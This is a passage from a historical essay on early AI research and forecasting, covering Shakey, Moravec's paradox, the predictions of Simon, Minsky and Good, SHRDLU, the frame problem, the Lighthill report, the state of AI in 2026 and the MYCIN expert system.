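The next step is to work out what each line means. In 1971 David Huffman and Maxwell Clowes independently published a method for blocks whose corners each join three faces. A line can have one of four labels:

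- convex, like the nearest edge of a box
- concave, like the line where a wall meets the floor
- boundary, where a face hides whatever is behind it, with the face on one side of the line
- boundary, with the face on the other side

Each line can have one of four labels, so there are 4² = 16 ways to label two lines that meet. Three lines can meet in an arrow, a fork or a T, and each shape can be labelled in 4³ = 64 ways. That makes 208 combinations in total, of which real blocks can produce only 18.

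A drawing of a cube has nine lines and therefore 4⁹ = 262,144 possible labellings. If the cube floats in front of the background, its six outer lines are boundaries. At three of the outer corners, an inner line meets two boundaries, and the list allows only the label "convex" for that inner line. All three inner lines must therefore be convex. The list also allows this at the fork where they meet, so the only remaining labelling is the one that describes a cube.

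A shadow on the table makes this program fail, because its edge can cause as big a jump in brightness as the edge of a block, and none of the four labels means "shadow". In his 1972 MIT thesis, David Waltz added labels for shadows and cracks, which helped because shadows have to fall in ways that fit the blocks. But he gave his program clean line drawings, so it did not have to find the lines in a camera picture.

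Finding the lines was harder. If two faces of a block have brightnesses of 90 and 95, a threshold of 10 misses the edge between them, and one missing line can leave a corner that matches nothing on the list. A threshold of 4 finds the edge but may also pick up wood grain. Writing on a cigarette pack adds many edges unrelated to its shape. In a cluttered scene, objects hide each other's corners, and a cup or a leaf has no corners of the required kind.

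Papert recognised part of the difficulty in 1966, when he wrote that a program could not separate objects from background without considerable analysis of their shapes and surfaces. But shapes are hard to analyse before the program knows where each object ends. *Knowledge for seeing*, an MIT working paper of the 1970s, attributed the poor performance of vision programs mainly to how little knowledge they could bring to the task. This explanation was largely right, but writing that knowledge down proved impractical. The network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 learned it from labelled photographs instead.

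### Shakey and the man from Life

Between 1966 and 1972, Charles Rosen's group at the Stanford Research Institute built Shakey, a wheeled robot with a television camera, a range finder and bump sensors. A computer in another room controlled it by radio. Shakey could find its way between rooms, recognise boxes and push them to requested places.

Shakey's planning program, STRIPS, listed for each action what had to be true beforehand and what the action changed. To push a box through a doorway, for example, the robot had to be next to the box, and the doorway had to be clear. Afterwards, the program deleted "the box is in room 1" from its description of the world and added "the box is in room 2". STRIPS planned by means-ends analysis, like the General Problem Solver, so if the robot was not next to the box, getting there became a subgoal.

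The researchers kept Shakey's surroundings as simple as they could. The rooms held a few large boxes and wedges with plain, flat faces, and dark baseboards helped the camera detect where the walls met the floor. STRIPS was built on the assumption that everything not mentioned in an action's description stayed the same, which is reasonable in a closed set of rooms but not in a house where children move things around. Planning alone could take several minutes. The roboticist Hans Moravec later wrote that on a very good day Shakey could make and carry out a plan over a period of hours.

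Life magazine gave a different account of Shakey in November 1970. In Darrach's *Shaky, the first electronic person* (the spelling is the article's), the robot rolls down a corridor at about four miles an hour, faster than most people walk, and looks into each room for a platform with a block on it. It then pushes a ramp against the platform, drives up and knocks the block off. Darrach added that with the right equipment and instructions it could explore the moon for months without direction from Earth, and that "a few equations" would let it recognise a familiar face.

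Bert Raphael, one of the Shakey project's leaders, said the group had been changing computers during Darrach's visit and "never demonstrated anything for him". According to the historian Daniel Crevier, whom Muehlhauser also quotes, Shakey could barely negotiate straight corridors. Darrach's article also contains the forecast of human-level intelligence that Minsky denied making. Raphael had an interest in distancing himself from the article, but Darrach's account is hard to reconcile with how slowly Shakey worked.

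### Moravec's explanation

As a student at Stanford, Moravec worked on a cart that in 1979 took about five hours to cross a room full of chairs. In the 1980s he pointed out that it was comparatively easy to make computers do well at checkers or intelligence tests, but very hard to make them see and move as well as a one-year-old child. This observation is now called Moravec's paradox.

Hans Moravec's explanation, in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*, is evolutionary. Animals that could not find food or escape predators died, so hundreds of millions of years of selection improved the parts of the brain that recognise things and guide movement. Calculation made no difference to survival, so people do it slowly and awkwardly. Seeing feels easy because these parts of the brain work without conscious effort, which is also why nobody could tell a programmer how it is done.

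Moravec's paradox is less reliable for predicting what machines will do next. Visual recognition evolved long before language, yet neural networks beat a practised person at labelling photographs in 2015, about eight years before language models could pass as human in conversation. Moravec could fairly reply that labelling photographs is only a small part of seeing.

He also estimated how much computing the old machinery does, starting from the retina, whose circuits are fairly well understood. They detect edges and movement in about a million small regions of the image, about ten times a second in each. In Moravec's experience, one such detection takes a robot's computer at least 100 instructions:

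1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1,000,000,000 instructions a second

The circuits weigh about 0.02 grams and the brain about 1,500 grams, or 75,000 times as much. If all brain tissue does as much work per gram as the circuits, the brain performs the equivalent of 75 trillion instructions a second, which Moravec rounded up to 100 trillion.

| Machine | Instructions per second | Time to do one second of the retina's work |
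|---|---|---|
| IBM 704 (1955) | 40,000 | about 7 hours |
| Typical robotics computer, 1970s and 1980s | 1 million | about 17 minutes |
| Home computer (2008) | 10 billion | 0.1 seconds |
| NVIDIA Rubin chip (2026) | 130 trillion | about 8 millionths of a second |

By Moravec's estimate, matching a whole brain would have taken 2.5 billion IBM 704s. Even if he was wrong by a factor of a thousand, the robot builders of the 1960s had far too little computing power.

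The weight of the retina's circuits is a minor problem. The dimensions he gives, a disc two centimetres across and a tenth of a millimetre thick, imply about 0.03 grams, which would lower the total to about 50 trillion. The assumption that the rest of the brain works like the retina is much less certain. Much of the brain's weight is long-distance wiring, which suggests that his figure is too high, but the retina does more than detect edges and movement, which suggests that it is too low. The estimate also assumes efficient programs for everything the brain does, which nobody knew how to write. It leaves out the computing needed to learn such programs from examples, which is enormous for modern networks.

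Moravec proposed a test of his own view. If computers became as powerful as the brain and robots still lacked some human or animal skill, brains might have a fundamental ability that computers lack. By his figures, a single chip is now as powerful as the brain, and robots still lack many such skills. This counts against the idea that computing power was the main obstacle. It is weaker evidence that brains have an ability computers lack, because robots have also had very little experience to learn from.

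Moravec's forecasts with specific dates depended on computing power. In 1999 he predicted that by 2010 robots as big as people, with minds like a lizard's, would be vacuuming, dusting, delivering packages and taking out the garbage. He kept that date when he updated the article in 2008. The forecast failed. In 2010 a robot at Berkeley could fold towels it had not seen before, but it needed about 25 minutes for each. He also predicted a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities by 2040 (the magazine's subheading says 2050), which cannot be judged yet.

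### Driverless cars and household robots

Cars have come furthest. In 1995 a computer steered Carnegie Mellon's Navlab V for more than 95 per cent of a trip across the United States, according to Scientific American, while people worked the accelerator and brakes. People also steered for the rest of the trip, up to 140 of about 2,800 miles, and it took another twenty-five years for cars to do without a person at the wheel.

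In February 2026 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, said it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, with nobody in the driver's seat. Its own researchers studied 56.7 million miles of such driving, up to January 2025, and found 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than they would expect from human drivers in the same places. Waymo has an interest in this result, but the study covers enough miles to be taken seriously.

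The cars still have trouble with unusual situations. When a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, many cars stopped and asked remote staff for confirmation. The requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and the stopped cars blocked streets. That month Waymo also recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses. Brooks predicted in 2018 that people were more likely to confine driverless cars to particular areas than to accept poor safety. So far he has been right, since Waymo's cars drive only where the company has prepared for them.

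Robots have also begun to do some surgery, which S. Gill of the computer maker Ferranti foresaw decades ago. He said in Time's *Machines with Experience* that, after long observation and training, machines might operate on patients, watching their own stitching with "television eyes". In July 2025, researchers at Johns Hopkins University reported that a robot trained on videos of surgeons had carried out one stage of gallbladder removal on eight organs from dead pigs without human help. Gill expected such machines to be much faster than surgeons, but this robot was slower.

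Household robots are much less capable. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a two-armed robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though it did not always succeed. Stanford researchers ran a contest that year with 50 household chores in a realistic simulation, and the winning program scored 26 per cent, including credit for partly finished chores. In January 2026 the company Figure released a video of its humanoid robot emptying and refilling a dishwasher in about four minutes with nobody steering it. A company's video of one kitchen is weak evidence of how often the robot fails.

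Moravec found that customers rejected warehouse robots that got stuck or ran over someone's foot after a month of perfect work, but tolerated a fault after six months. To meet that six-month standard, a household robot that handles 100 objects a day would have to handle about 18,000 in a row without a serious mistake.

Recognising a cup, the last item on Papert's list for August 1966, is now easier for a robot than handling one. The robot has to judge how the cup will slip, what is behind it and how hard to grip, and much of this depends on touch, which most robots have only in a crude form. Training could supply some of the missing skill, as it did for language. But language models learn from text that people had already written, whereas hardly anyone had recorded the forces and movements of hands doing housework. Companies now pay people to steer robots through chores all day to collect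 this data.

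## Human-level intelligence within a generation

A few forecasters went beyond chess, translation or robots and predicted human-level AI, a machine that would match people across the range of intellectual work. Muehlhauser found that most early AI researchers published no opinion on when this would happen. The dates people remember come mainly from Simon, Minsky and the mathematician I. J. Good. Popular histories usually trace the optimism to the Dartmouth workshop.

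### The Dartmouth proposal

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) outlined a two-month study by ten people. The study was based on the conjecture that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" could in principle be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. The researchers wanted machines to use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought a carefully chosen group could make "a significant advance" on one or more of these problems in a summer.

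The Dartmouth proposal would have met its goal with progress on a single problem, and its four proposers gave no date for human-level AI. This is much weaker than the promise to solve artificial intelligence in one summer that people sometimes describe. Armstrong and colleagues call the proposal's predictions "very wrong" because every task on its list turned out to be far harder than the proposers thought. That judgment is a little harsh given the proposal's wording, but fair given what the proposers hoped for. McCarthy admitted in 2006 that the workshop had not lived up to his expectations, mainly because AI was harder than he and the others had thought.

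"A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence" (1955) anticipated some of the difficulties. It noted that a machine could solve any well-defined problem by trying all possible answers in order, but that this was inefficient, and that nobody had a good theory of how much calculation a problem needs. Cook and Karp supplied part of such a theory in the 1970s.

The Dartmouth proposal was half right about the main obstacle. It said that computers might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but that the larger problem was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". Nathaniel Rochester, who co-wrote the proposal, had helped design the IBM 701, which had 73,728 bits of memory, about nine kilobytes. Nobody knew how to write the programs, but the ones that eventually worked also needed many millions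 of times more memory than the 701 had.

Armstrong and colleagues think the plan would have looked reasonable in 1955. The proposers had long experience of turning complicated problems into simple models that worked. Computers were already doing calculations that had required highly trained people, and nobody had a strong reason to think that understanding an English sentence would be harder.

### "Any work that a man can do"

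In 1960, three years after the forecasts about chess and theorems, Simon wrote his most quoted sentence in the essay "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?" He predicted that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", meaning by 1980.

People who quote the sentence usually leave out the next one, in which Simon turned from technology to economics. He expected firms to divide work by comparative advantage, giving each worker or machine the jobs it does relatively best. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) reprints his example. Suppose a computer is a thousand times as fast as a bookkeeper at arithmetic and a hundred times as fast as a stenographer at taking dictation. An hour of computer time then replaces 1,000 hours of bookkeeping or 100 hours of dictation. A firm with limited computer time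 will use it for bookkeeping and keep its stenographers, even though the computer is faster at both jobs.

Muehlhauser thinks the passage makes it less clear that Simon was predicting human-level AI. But people would have a comparative advantage in something even if machines were better at everything, so the passage does not weaken Simon's claim about what machines would be able to do. Elsewhere in the essay, he expected that in much less than twenty-five years it would be technically possible to replace people in "any and all human functions in organizations." He also wrote that it would be surprising if machines did not match the brain's problem-solving within ten years, though he thought eyes, hands and legs were much further off. In context, Simon was still forecasting human-level AI by 1980, and the forecast failed.

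Simon's forecast about jobs did much better. He expected people to keep work that involved rough surroundings, unusual problems or dealing with people face to face, and Langlois thinks the essay's predictions have held up remarkably well. They held up partly for a reason Simon did not give. In 1980 people still drove earth-moving machines because no computer could. Langlois adds that it is often cheaper to simplify the surroundings than to build a flexible machine. Railway companies, for example, laid tracks instead of inventing a locomotive that could walk.

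According to Langlois, Simon told the magazine Omni in 1994 that all his predictions had come true except the one about chess, which was out by a factor of four. It is hard to see how he could have been counting the predictions in this essay.

### Minsky's generation and Good's moving date

Minsky was 33 when he wrote in 1961 that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence", and he added that Simon and his colleagues probably agreed. On a panel that year he said that even an IBM 704 with a larger memory might be able to match a person's intelligence in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. Both remarks are too hedged to count as clear failures, but Minsky died in 2016, before machines had surpassed people in general intelligence.

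In 1967 Minsky was much more definite. He wrote in the introduction to his textbook *Computation* that he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm", and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline was between 1992 and 1997. By 1997 a computer had beaten the world chess champion, but computers still could not hold a conversation or reliably name the objects in a photograph.

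Good had worked with Turing on German naval codes during the war. He gave more dates than anyone else, and Muehlhauser traced four of them:

| Year of the forecast | What Good expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | "a really useful artificial brain" | about 1979, with a range from 1972 to 1989 |
| 1962 | a machine that starts an explosive development in science | 1978 |
| 1965 | an "ultraintelligent machine" | more probably than not within the twentieth century |
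| 1970 | an ultraintelligent machine | about 1994, give or take ten years |

The range in the first row comes from Good's own formula, 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives 13 to 30 years. He made this estimate conditional on somebody building such a brain within a hundred years, which he thought only more likely than not. In 1962 he put the cost at 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars, or between $50 million and $5 billion. In the eight years from 1962 to 1970, he postponed his predicted date by sixteen years.

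Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He expected it to design better machines than people could, which would design better ones still, and he called the result an intelligence explosion. He thought this might be close because evolution had taken billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years involved human forms. He concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would then be possible at many times the expense, and one with that of a baby Newton would cost little more. People could then educate the machine and teach it how it was built.

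Language models learned to prove theorems without anyone first building a machine with a lizard's abilities, so the argument has the stages in the wrong order. Its underlying assumption, that what took evolution longest will also take engineers longest, is still a reasonable guess and would explain why robots have been so difficult.

### What Life magazine printed

The boldest forecast appeared in Life on 20 November 1970, when Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years", or between 1973 and 1978, there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being". It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Then it would start to educate itself, reach genius level within a few months, and have incalculable powers a few months later.

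Minsky denied having said this. According to two histories cited by Muehlhauser, Minsky wrote a rebuttal soon after the article came out, but Muehlhauser did not find a copy. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky called the quotation "made up" and said that at the time he had agreed with McCarthy's remark that a really hard effort would produce an intelligent system in four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky using this line before 1981, and McCarthy's own version, "five to 500 years", first appears in 1977, so Minsky may have been remembering a later opinion.

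Darrach was a careless reporter who exaggerated what Shakey could do and called Alan Turing "Ronald", but some of his material about MIT fits other evidence. He reported that Minsky and Papert had begun a two-year project to make a computer understand nursery rhymes, and quoted Papert as saying it took "a page of instructions" to tell a machine that when Mary had a little lamb, she didn't have it for lunch. Their laboratory's *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* lists "common-sense" understanding of stories among hard problems.

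Researchers who had only just started on nursery rhymes were unlikely to expect a machine that could read Shakespeare in three years. Minsky had also allowed a whole generation in 1967. These points make his denial plausible but don't prove it, because people often speak more loosely to a journalist than in print. It is safer to treat the quotation as something Life printed and the 1967 sentence as evidence of what Minsky believed. The same caution applies to another famous line from the article, that if people are lucky, the machines "might decide to keep us as pets".

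According to Darrach, other researchers thought Minsky's timetable was too optimistic, and "give us 15 years" was a common reply, but they all agreed that such a machine would come. He did not name them at that point. A survey two years later gives some idea of what the field thought.

### Sixty-seven computer scientists

Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, published the results of a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in machine intelligence or close to it. Donald Michie, another of Turing's wartime colleagues, led research on the subject at the University of Edinburgh. The question was when computing systems would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Muehlhauser gives the answers:

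| Time from 1972 | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 20 years or less (by 1992) | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years (1992 to 2022) | 32% |
| more than 50 years (after 2022) | 42% |

About a quarter of respondents expected human-level AI by 1992, and the median respondent chose a date between 1992 and 2022. Good's date of 1994 and Minsky's estimate of a generation from 1967 fall just after 1992, so both men were somewhat more optimistic than most of their colleagues. People who held the "15 years" view that Darrach reported as common would have been in the smallest group.

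The survey came after several years of disappointments, so it cannot show what researchers believed in 1960. Moravec wrote that when McCarthy started Stanford's AI project in 1963, his aim of building a fully intelligent machine within ten years still seemed plausible. Nobody asked the respondents how sure they were. Armstrong and colleagues take the survey as a hint that experts who choose to publish forecasts think differently from the rest of their field, but they call it a single data point. Over a third of the 95 dated forecasts they collected put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the time of writing. Simon's twenty-year forecast and three of Good's four dates fit this pattern.

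Many researchers who thought such machines were distant still took them seriously. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, a history of the period, reports that researchers in the 1970s worried about what political megalomaniacs might do with machine intelligence, but preferred not to act until the machines were more capable.

### SHRDLU's table of blocks

SHRDLU, a program Terry Winograd finished at MIT around 1970, seemed to justify the optimism. It conversed in typed English about a microworld, a small artificial domain in which a programmer can list everything that matters. This one was a simulated table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box, and an arm to move them.

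Suppose someone tells SHRDLU to put the red pyramid on the green block, and a blue block is in the way. The program works roughly like this:

1. It parses the sentence and finds a verb and two descriptions of objects.
2. It turns "the red pyramid" into a search of its list of facts for something that is both red and a pyramid. If it finds several, it checks which of them the conversation has mentioned recently, or asks.
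3. It turns "put on" into a goal. The top of the green block has to be clear, so moving the blue block becomes a subgoal.
4. It moves the blue block and then the pyramid, and updates its list of facts.

SHRDLU kept a record of its goals, so it could explain afterwards that it had moved a blue block to make room for a pyramid. The program could work out what "it" and "the one" referred to, and could learn a new word from a definition. No earlier program had combined grammar, meaning and planning so well.

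SHRDLU was hard to extend a little at a time, from blocks to furniture and then to the rest of the world, because its words were defined only in terms of the table. "On" meant that one object supported another, which is no help with a person on the phone, a house on fire or a meeting on Tuesday. The program could also treat anything missing from its list of facts, such as a yellow block, as false, because the list was complete. That method wouldn't work for a real kitchen, because nobody has a complete list of the facts about one.

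New kinds of things also interact with old ones. If Winograd had added water, he would have needed rules for which objects float, which get wet and what happens when the box leaks. With n kinds of things, n(n − 1)/2 pairs might need such a rule. Ten kinds make 45 pairs, and ten thousand make about 50 million. Many pairs need no special rule, but someone has to work out which ones. Winograd eventually gave up this line of research and turned to designing software for people to use.

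Michie showed how much knowledge ordinary language takes with Terry Winograd's example of city councilmen who refuse some women a permit for a demonstration because "they feared violence". Here "they" means the councilmen, but it would mean the women if the reason were that "they advocated revolution". The grammar is the same in both sentences, so a program needs information about what councilmen and demonstrators are likely to want to tell which group is meant. Michie concluded that the knowledge needed to understand any text is limited only by what its author knows.

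### Jack's second kite

Common-sense knowledge is the unstated everyday knowledge that people use to understand language and act. Eugene Charniak, a student of Minsky's, studied it through children's stories in his 1972 thesis. In one story, Penny and Janet go to a shop to buy presents for Jack's birthday. Janet decides to buy a kite. Penny tells her not to, because Jack has a kite and will make her take it back.

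Any six-year-old knows that "it" is the new kite, even though the last kite mentioned is the one Jack already has. To work this out, a program would need facts such as these:

- People give presents on birthdays, and they often buy them in shops.
- A present should be something that the other person wants.
- Someone who has a kite probably does not want a second one, although someone who has money or marbles usually wants more.
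- People can return an unwanted present to the shop it came from.
- Jack's old kite did not come from Janet, so he has no reason to make her return it.

Each of these facts has exceptions. Jack might collect kites, or his old one might have a hole in it. Hardly anyone had written such facts down, because readers already knew them. If each one takes a page of instructions, as Papert said of Mary's lamb, a program with only a hundred thousand of them needs a hundred thousand pages. Later projects, notably Cyc, still tried to write them all down.

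The same story illustrates the frame problem, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named in 1969. If Janet ignores the advice and buys the kite, the program records that she now owns it and has less money. It also has to work out whether Jack still owns his old kite, whether it is still his birthday, and whether Penny is still in the shop. People don't notice these questions. In ordinary logic, however, a purchase implies nothing about the things it doesn't affect, so the programmer has to add statements, called frame axioms, that those things stay the same. With 100 kinds of action and 1,000 kinds of fact, there could be close to 100,000 frame axioms, and the program has to reason with them at every step.

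Michie describes how quickly this becomes unmanageable in perhaps the simplest world anyone had seriously discussed. A blind robot can go to either of two places, "here" and "there", pick something up, or let go. Everything "here" is red, and the robot has to get a red thing "there". The solution has four steps: let go, go here, pick up, go there. Yet the frame axioms made it impractical for a program to find this plan by logical deduction.

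Shakey's planner avoided frame axioms by assuming that an action changed only what its description listed. That assumption fails when an action has indirect effects. If Janet puts a kite in a bag at the shop and takes the bag home, a program that updates only the bag's location will still record the kite as being in the shop.

Logicians later found a neater solution. In 1991 Raymond Reiter showed how to use one statement for each kind of fact instead of one for each combination of fact and action. For example, Jack owns a kite after an action if the action gave it to him, or if he owned it before and the action didn't take it away. In the example above, this reduces 100,000 statements to about 1,000. But someone still has to list all the ways Jack could lose a kite, such as the wind blowing it away, a tree catching it or a younger brother taking it.

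Philosophers use "frame problem" more broadly, for the difficulty of ignoring what is irrelevant without first examining it. Langlois borrows Daniel Dennett's example of someone going to the refrigerator to make a midnight snack. A person never considers most of what could logically happen on the way. A program that checks every possibility never gets as far as making the snack, while one that checks none will eventually make a mistake such as putting the milk in the oven. Programs lacked the necessary knowledge, and supplying it made the number of possible inferences explode.

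### Lighthill's verdict and the replies

By 1972 the British Science Research Council was getting more and more applications for AI funding, and it asked an outsider, the Cambridge applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill, for an opinion. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers, including Minsky, McCarthy, Michie and Winograd.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill (1972) divided the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read print or recognise speech. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. He thought both had clear aims and some respectable results, though less than people had hoped for. Category B was building robots, by which he meant devices that mimic human abilities without doing any useful job, such as SHRDLU and the robots that stacked blocks. He thought only category B could make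 AI a single subject, and that progress there had been the most discouraging. He concluded that no part of the field had produced discoveries with "the major impact that was then promised".

Lighthill's main technical explanation was the combinatorial explosion, which made methods that worked on table-top problems fail in larger worlds. The programs that succeeded did so because people had built knowledge of one narrow subject into them. This was a good diagnosis, but he weakened it by speculating that men built robots to make up for being unable to give birth, an idea he called highly uncertain.

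McCarthy already knew about the combinatorial explosion, having helped to write the Dartmouth proposal's warning against trying all answers. In a review of Lighthill's survey, he objected that its three categories left out AI itself, which he saw as the study of problem-solving, whether by animals or machines. In his memorandum *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1973), he still expected machines to do any intellectual task that people can, faster and more reliably, but he wrote only that this would "ultimately" be possible.

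The Council published the survey with comments by Michie and three others (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973, *Lighthill Report*). In his Nature article of the same year, Michie compared AI to aerodynamics, which applies to birds as well as aeroplanes. He wanted a theory of intelligent processes wherever they occur. He also wrote that stacking blocks only feels easy because a lifetime of practice has made everyone a grandmaster at coordinating hand and eye.

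Michie called the combinatorial explosion the "natural enemy" of AI researchers and said that nearly all their craft went into fighting it with knowledge. In one of his examples, a puzzle of McCarthy's, two opposite corner squares are removed from a chessboard, and the solver must try to cover the other 62 squares with 31 dominoes, each of which covers two adjacent squares. A program that tries one arrangement after another has an enormous number to search. But opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so the task is impossible.

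The example supports Lighthill as well as Michie, because a person has to think of the colours. Nobody had a program that could find such ideas by itself. Lighthill was right about the programs of 1972, but he was too quick to conclude that the field had no common methods to find. One such method, the transformer, is now used for translation, conversation, images and robot control.

Lighthill's survey was the basis for the British government's decision to end support for AI research in all but two universities, according to the Russell and Norvig textbook that Muehlhauser quotes. American military funding for AI also fell at about this time. Forecasts of human-level AI almost stopped. In the collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser examined, only three were made between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by David Waltz. All three were based on the growth of computing power.

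### Where things stand in late 2026

Language models have acquired much of the common-sense knowledge that nobody managed to write down. People rarely state that a boy with one kite doesn't want another, but they often write about disappointing presents, and a network that learns to predict such text picks up the pattern. In 2011 Hector Levesque proposed a test made of pairs of sentences like Winograd's about the councilmen. The best program in a 2016 contest got 58 per cent of such questions right, not much better than guessing. By 2019 a neural network trained on text got about 90 per cent, far more than any hand-written program had. Some of the questions could be answered through simple word associations, so the score somewhat overstates the network's understanding.

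These models have no list of facts to update, so they don't need frame axioms. But they still have to track what has changed during a long task, and small errors add up. A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and never detects its mistakes will complete a 100-step task correctly only about 37 per cent of the time.

A test published in October 2025 came close to measuring Simon's "any work that a man can do", at least for work done on a computer. The *Remote Labor Index*, by researchers at Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, tested AI agents, which are systems that use a computer on their own, on 240 projects that freelancers had already done for pay, such as architectural designs, animations and data analysis. The best agent produced work that a client would have accepted in 2.5 per cent of cases. That result is a year old, and the models have improved a great deal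 since. Physical work is further behind, as the household contest of 2025 showed, so Simon was right that eyes, hands and legs would take longer than thinking.

Minsky's 1967 forecast that few compartments of intellect would remain outside the machine's realm looks better than it did twenty years ago. Machines now converse, translate, write programs and help to prove famous theorems, so the forecast has arguably come true, about thirty years late. Good's ultraintelligent machine is a much higher standard, because it would have to surpass the cleverest people in every intellectual activity.

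Experts' predictions of when human-level AI will arrive still differ by decades. In October 2024 Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wrote that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields could arrive as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. He has a commercial interest in AI, and a prediction of what "could" happen is no easier to test than Minsky's prediction of what "may" happen. In 2018 the longtime roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted that no robot would seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048.

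The largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), collected answers from 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. A year earlier, the forecast date for the same question was 2060. Researchers might well give an even earlier date now, since the survey predates the models that prove new theorems.

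The researchers also asked some participants when machines would be able to do every occupation, instead of every task. The combined answer was 2116, 69 years later than the answer for tasks. The two dates should be close, because a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every job.

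## Expert systems and Japan's Fifth Generation project

By the early 1980s, few researchers still predicted when human-level AI would arrive. The new forecasts were about expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to one narrow field. Researchers had already written one that looked for metal ores and another that worked out the structure of molecules, and companies now promised similar programs for many other professions. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts the investment at about $1 billion in 1985. One company that sold a tool for building expert systems said in its brochure that artificial intelligence had finally come of age.

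Muehlhauser concludes that this optimism was mostly about useful, narrow products. He quotes a 1984 Fortune article that called expert systems the biggest technology craze since genetic engineering. The enthusiasts it described imagined one program that would combine the knowledge of medical specialists to outperform any single doctor, and another that would gather and analyse information from many sources and offer advice. Both ideas were ambitious, but neither was a forecast of human-level AI.

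Some buyers expected more from expert systems. In *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), the transcript of a 1984 panel, Roger Schank of Yale describes a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park for expert-system companies. The developer thought an expert system held everything a person knew. When Schank told him that nobody could do that yet, he replied, "No, but that's what expert systems are." Japan's Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982, also aimed well beyond narrow products.

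### Three rules in the style of MYCIN

In 1972, a group at Stanford began work on MYCIN, which advised doctors on antibiotics for blood infections and meningitis. *Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976) prints some of its rules in English. Rules 2 and 3 below are shortened from two of these, and rule 1 is a simplified rule in the same style.

1. If the organism stains Gram-negative, is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that it is bacteroides.
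2. If the organism is bacteroides, choose from clindamycin (0.99), chloramphenicol (0.99), erythromycin (0.57), tetracycline (0.28) and carbenicillin (0.27).
3. If the patient has meningitis, rule out clindamycin, erythromycin and three other drugs.

The program works backwards from its goal, which is to recommend a drug. Rule 2 can recommend one, but it requires the identity of the organism. The program therefore searches for rules that identify organisms and finds rule 1. That rule requires laboratory results, which no other rule can supply, so the program prompts the doctor for them.

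Suppose the doctor is certain about the stain and the shape, but gives only 0.8 for growth without oxygen. The program takes the weakest of the three conditions and multiplies it by the strength of the rule:

0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

MYCIN acted on any conclusion with a certainty factor above 0.2, so rule 2 applies and puts five drugs on the list. Rule 3 makes the program ask whether the patient has meningitis. If the answer is yes, the program removes clindamycin and erythromycin, which leaves chloramphenicol as the best choice.

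These numbers, called certainty factors, are not probabilities. If another rule had separately supported bacteroides with a strength of 0.5, the program would have closed half of the remaining gap to 1:

0.56 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.56) = 0.78

A doctor could ask why MYCIN needed a particular fact, and the program would show the rule it was working on. But rule 3 does not give the medical reason for ruling out clindamycin, which is that too little of the drug reaches the fluid around the brain. MYCIN could apply the rule without any information about the brain or the fluid around it.

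### MYCIN's blind test and R1's savings

The group tested MYCIN more carefully than most AI researchers had tested their systems. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) used the records of ten meningitis cases chosen because they were difficult to diagnose. MYCIN, seven Stanford doctors and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged these prescriptions, along with the treatment each patient had received, without knowing that one set came from a computer.

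| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists | 34 to 50 (average 55.5%) | 0 or 1 each |
| Specialist in training | 48 (60%) | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 46 (57.5%) | 0 |
| Junior hospital doctor | 36 (45%) | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but only two ratings ahead of the best specialist, which suggests it was about as good as the specialists. The scores are low because the judges often disagreed. The doctors who treated the patients also covered every treatable organism, but by prescribing several broad antibiotics at once. In six of the eight cases where they gave two or three drugs, one or none would have been enough. Ten cases are too few to show much about how MYCIN would have done on an ordinary ward, and a person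 had already examined each patient and decided which facts to write down.

The group meant to try MYCIN on hospital wards but never did. It retired the medical rules in 1978, according to its review of the project, *Major Lessons from This Work*.

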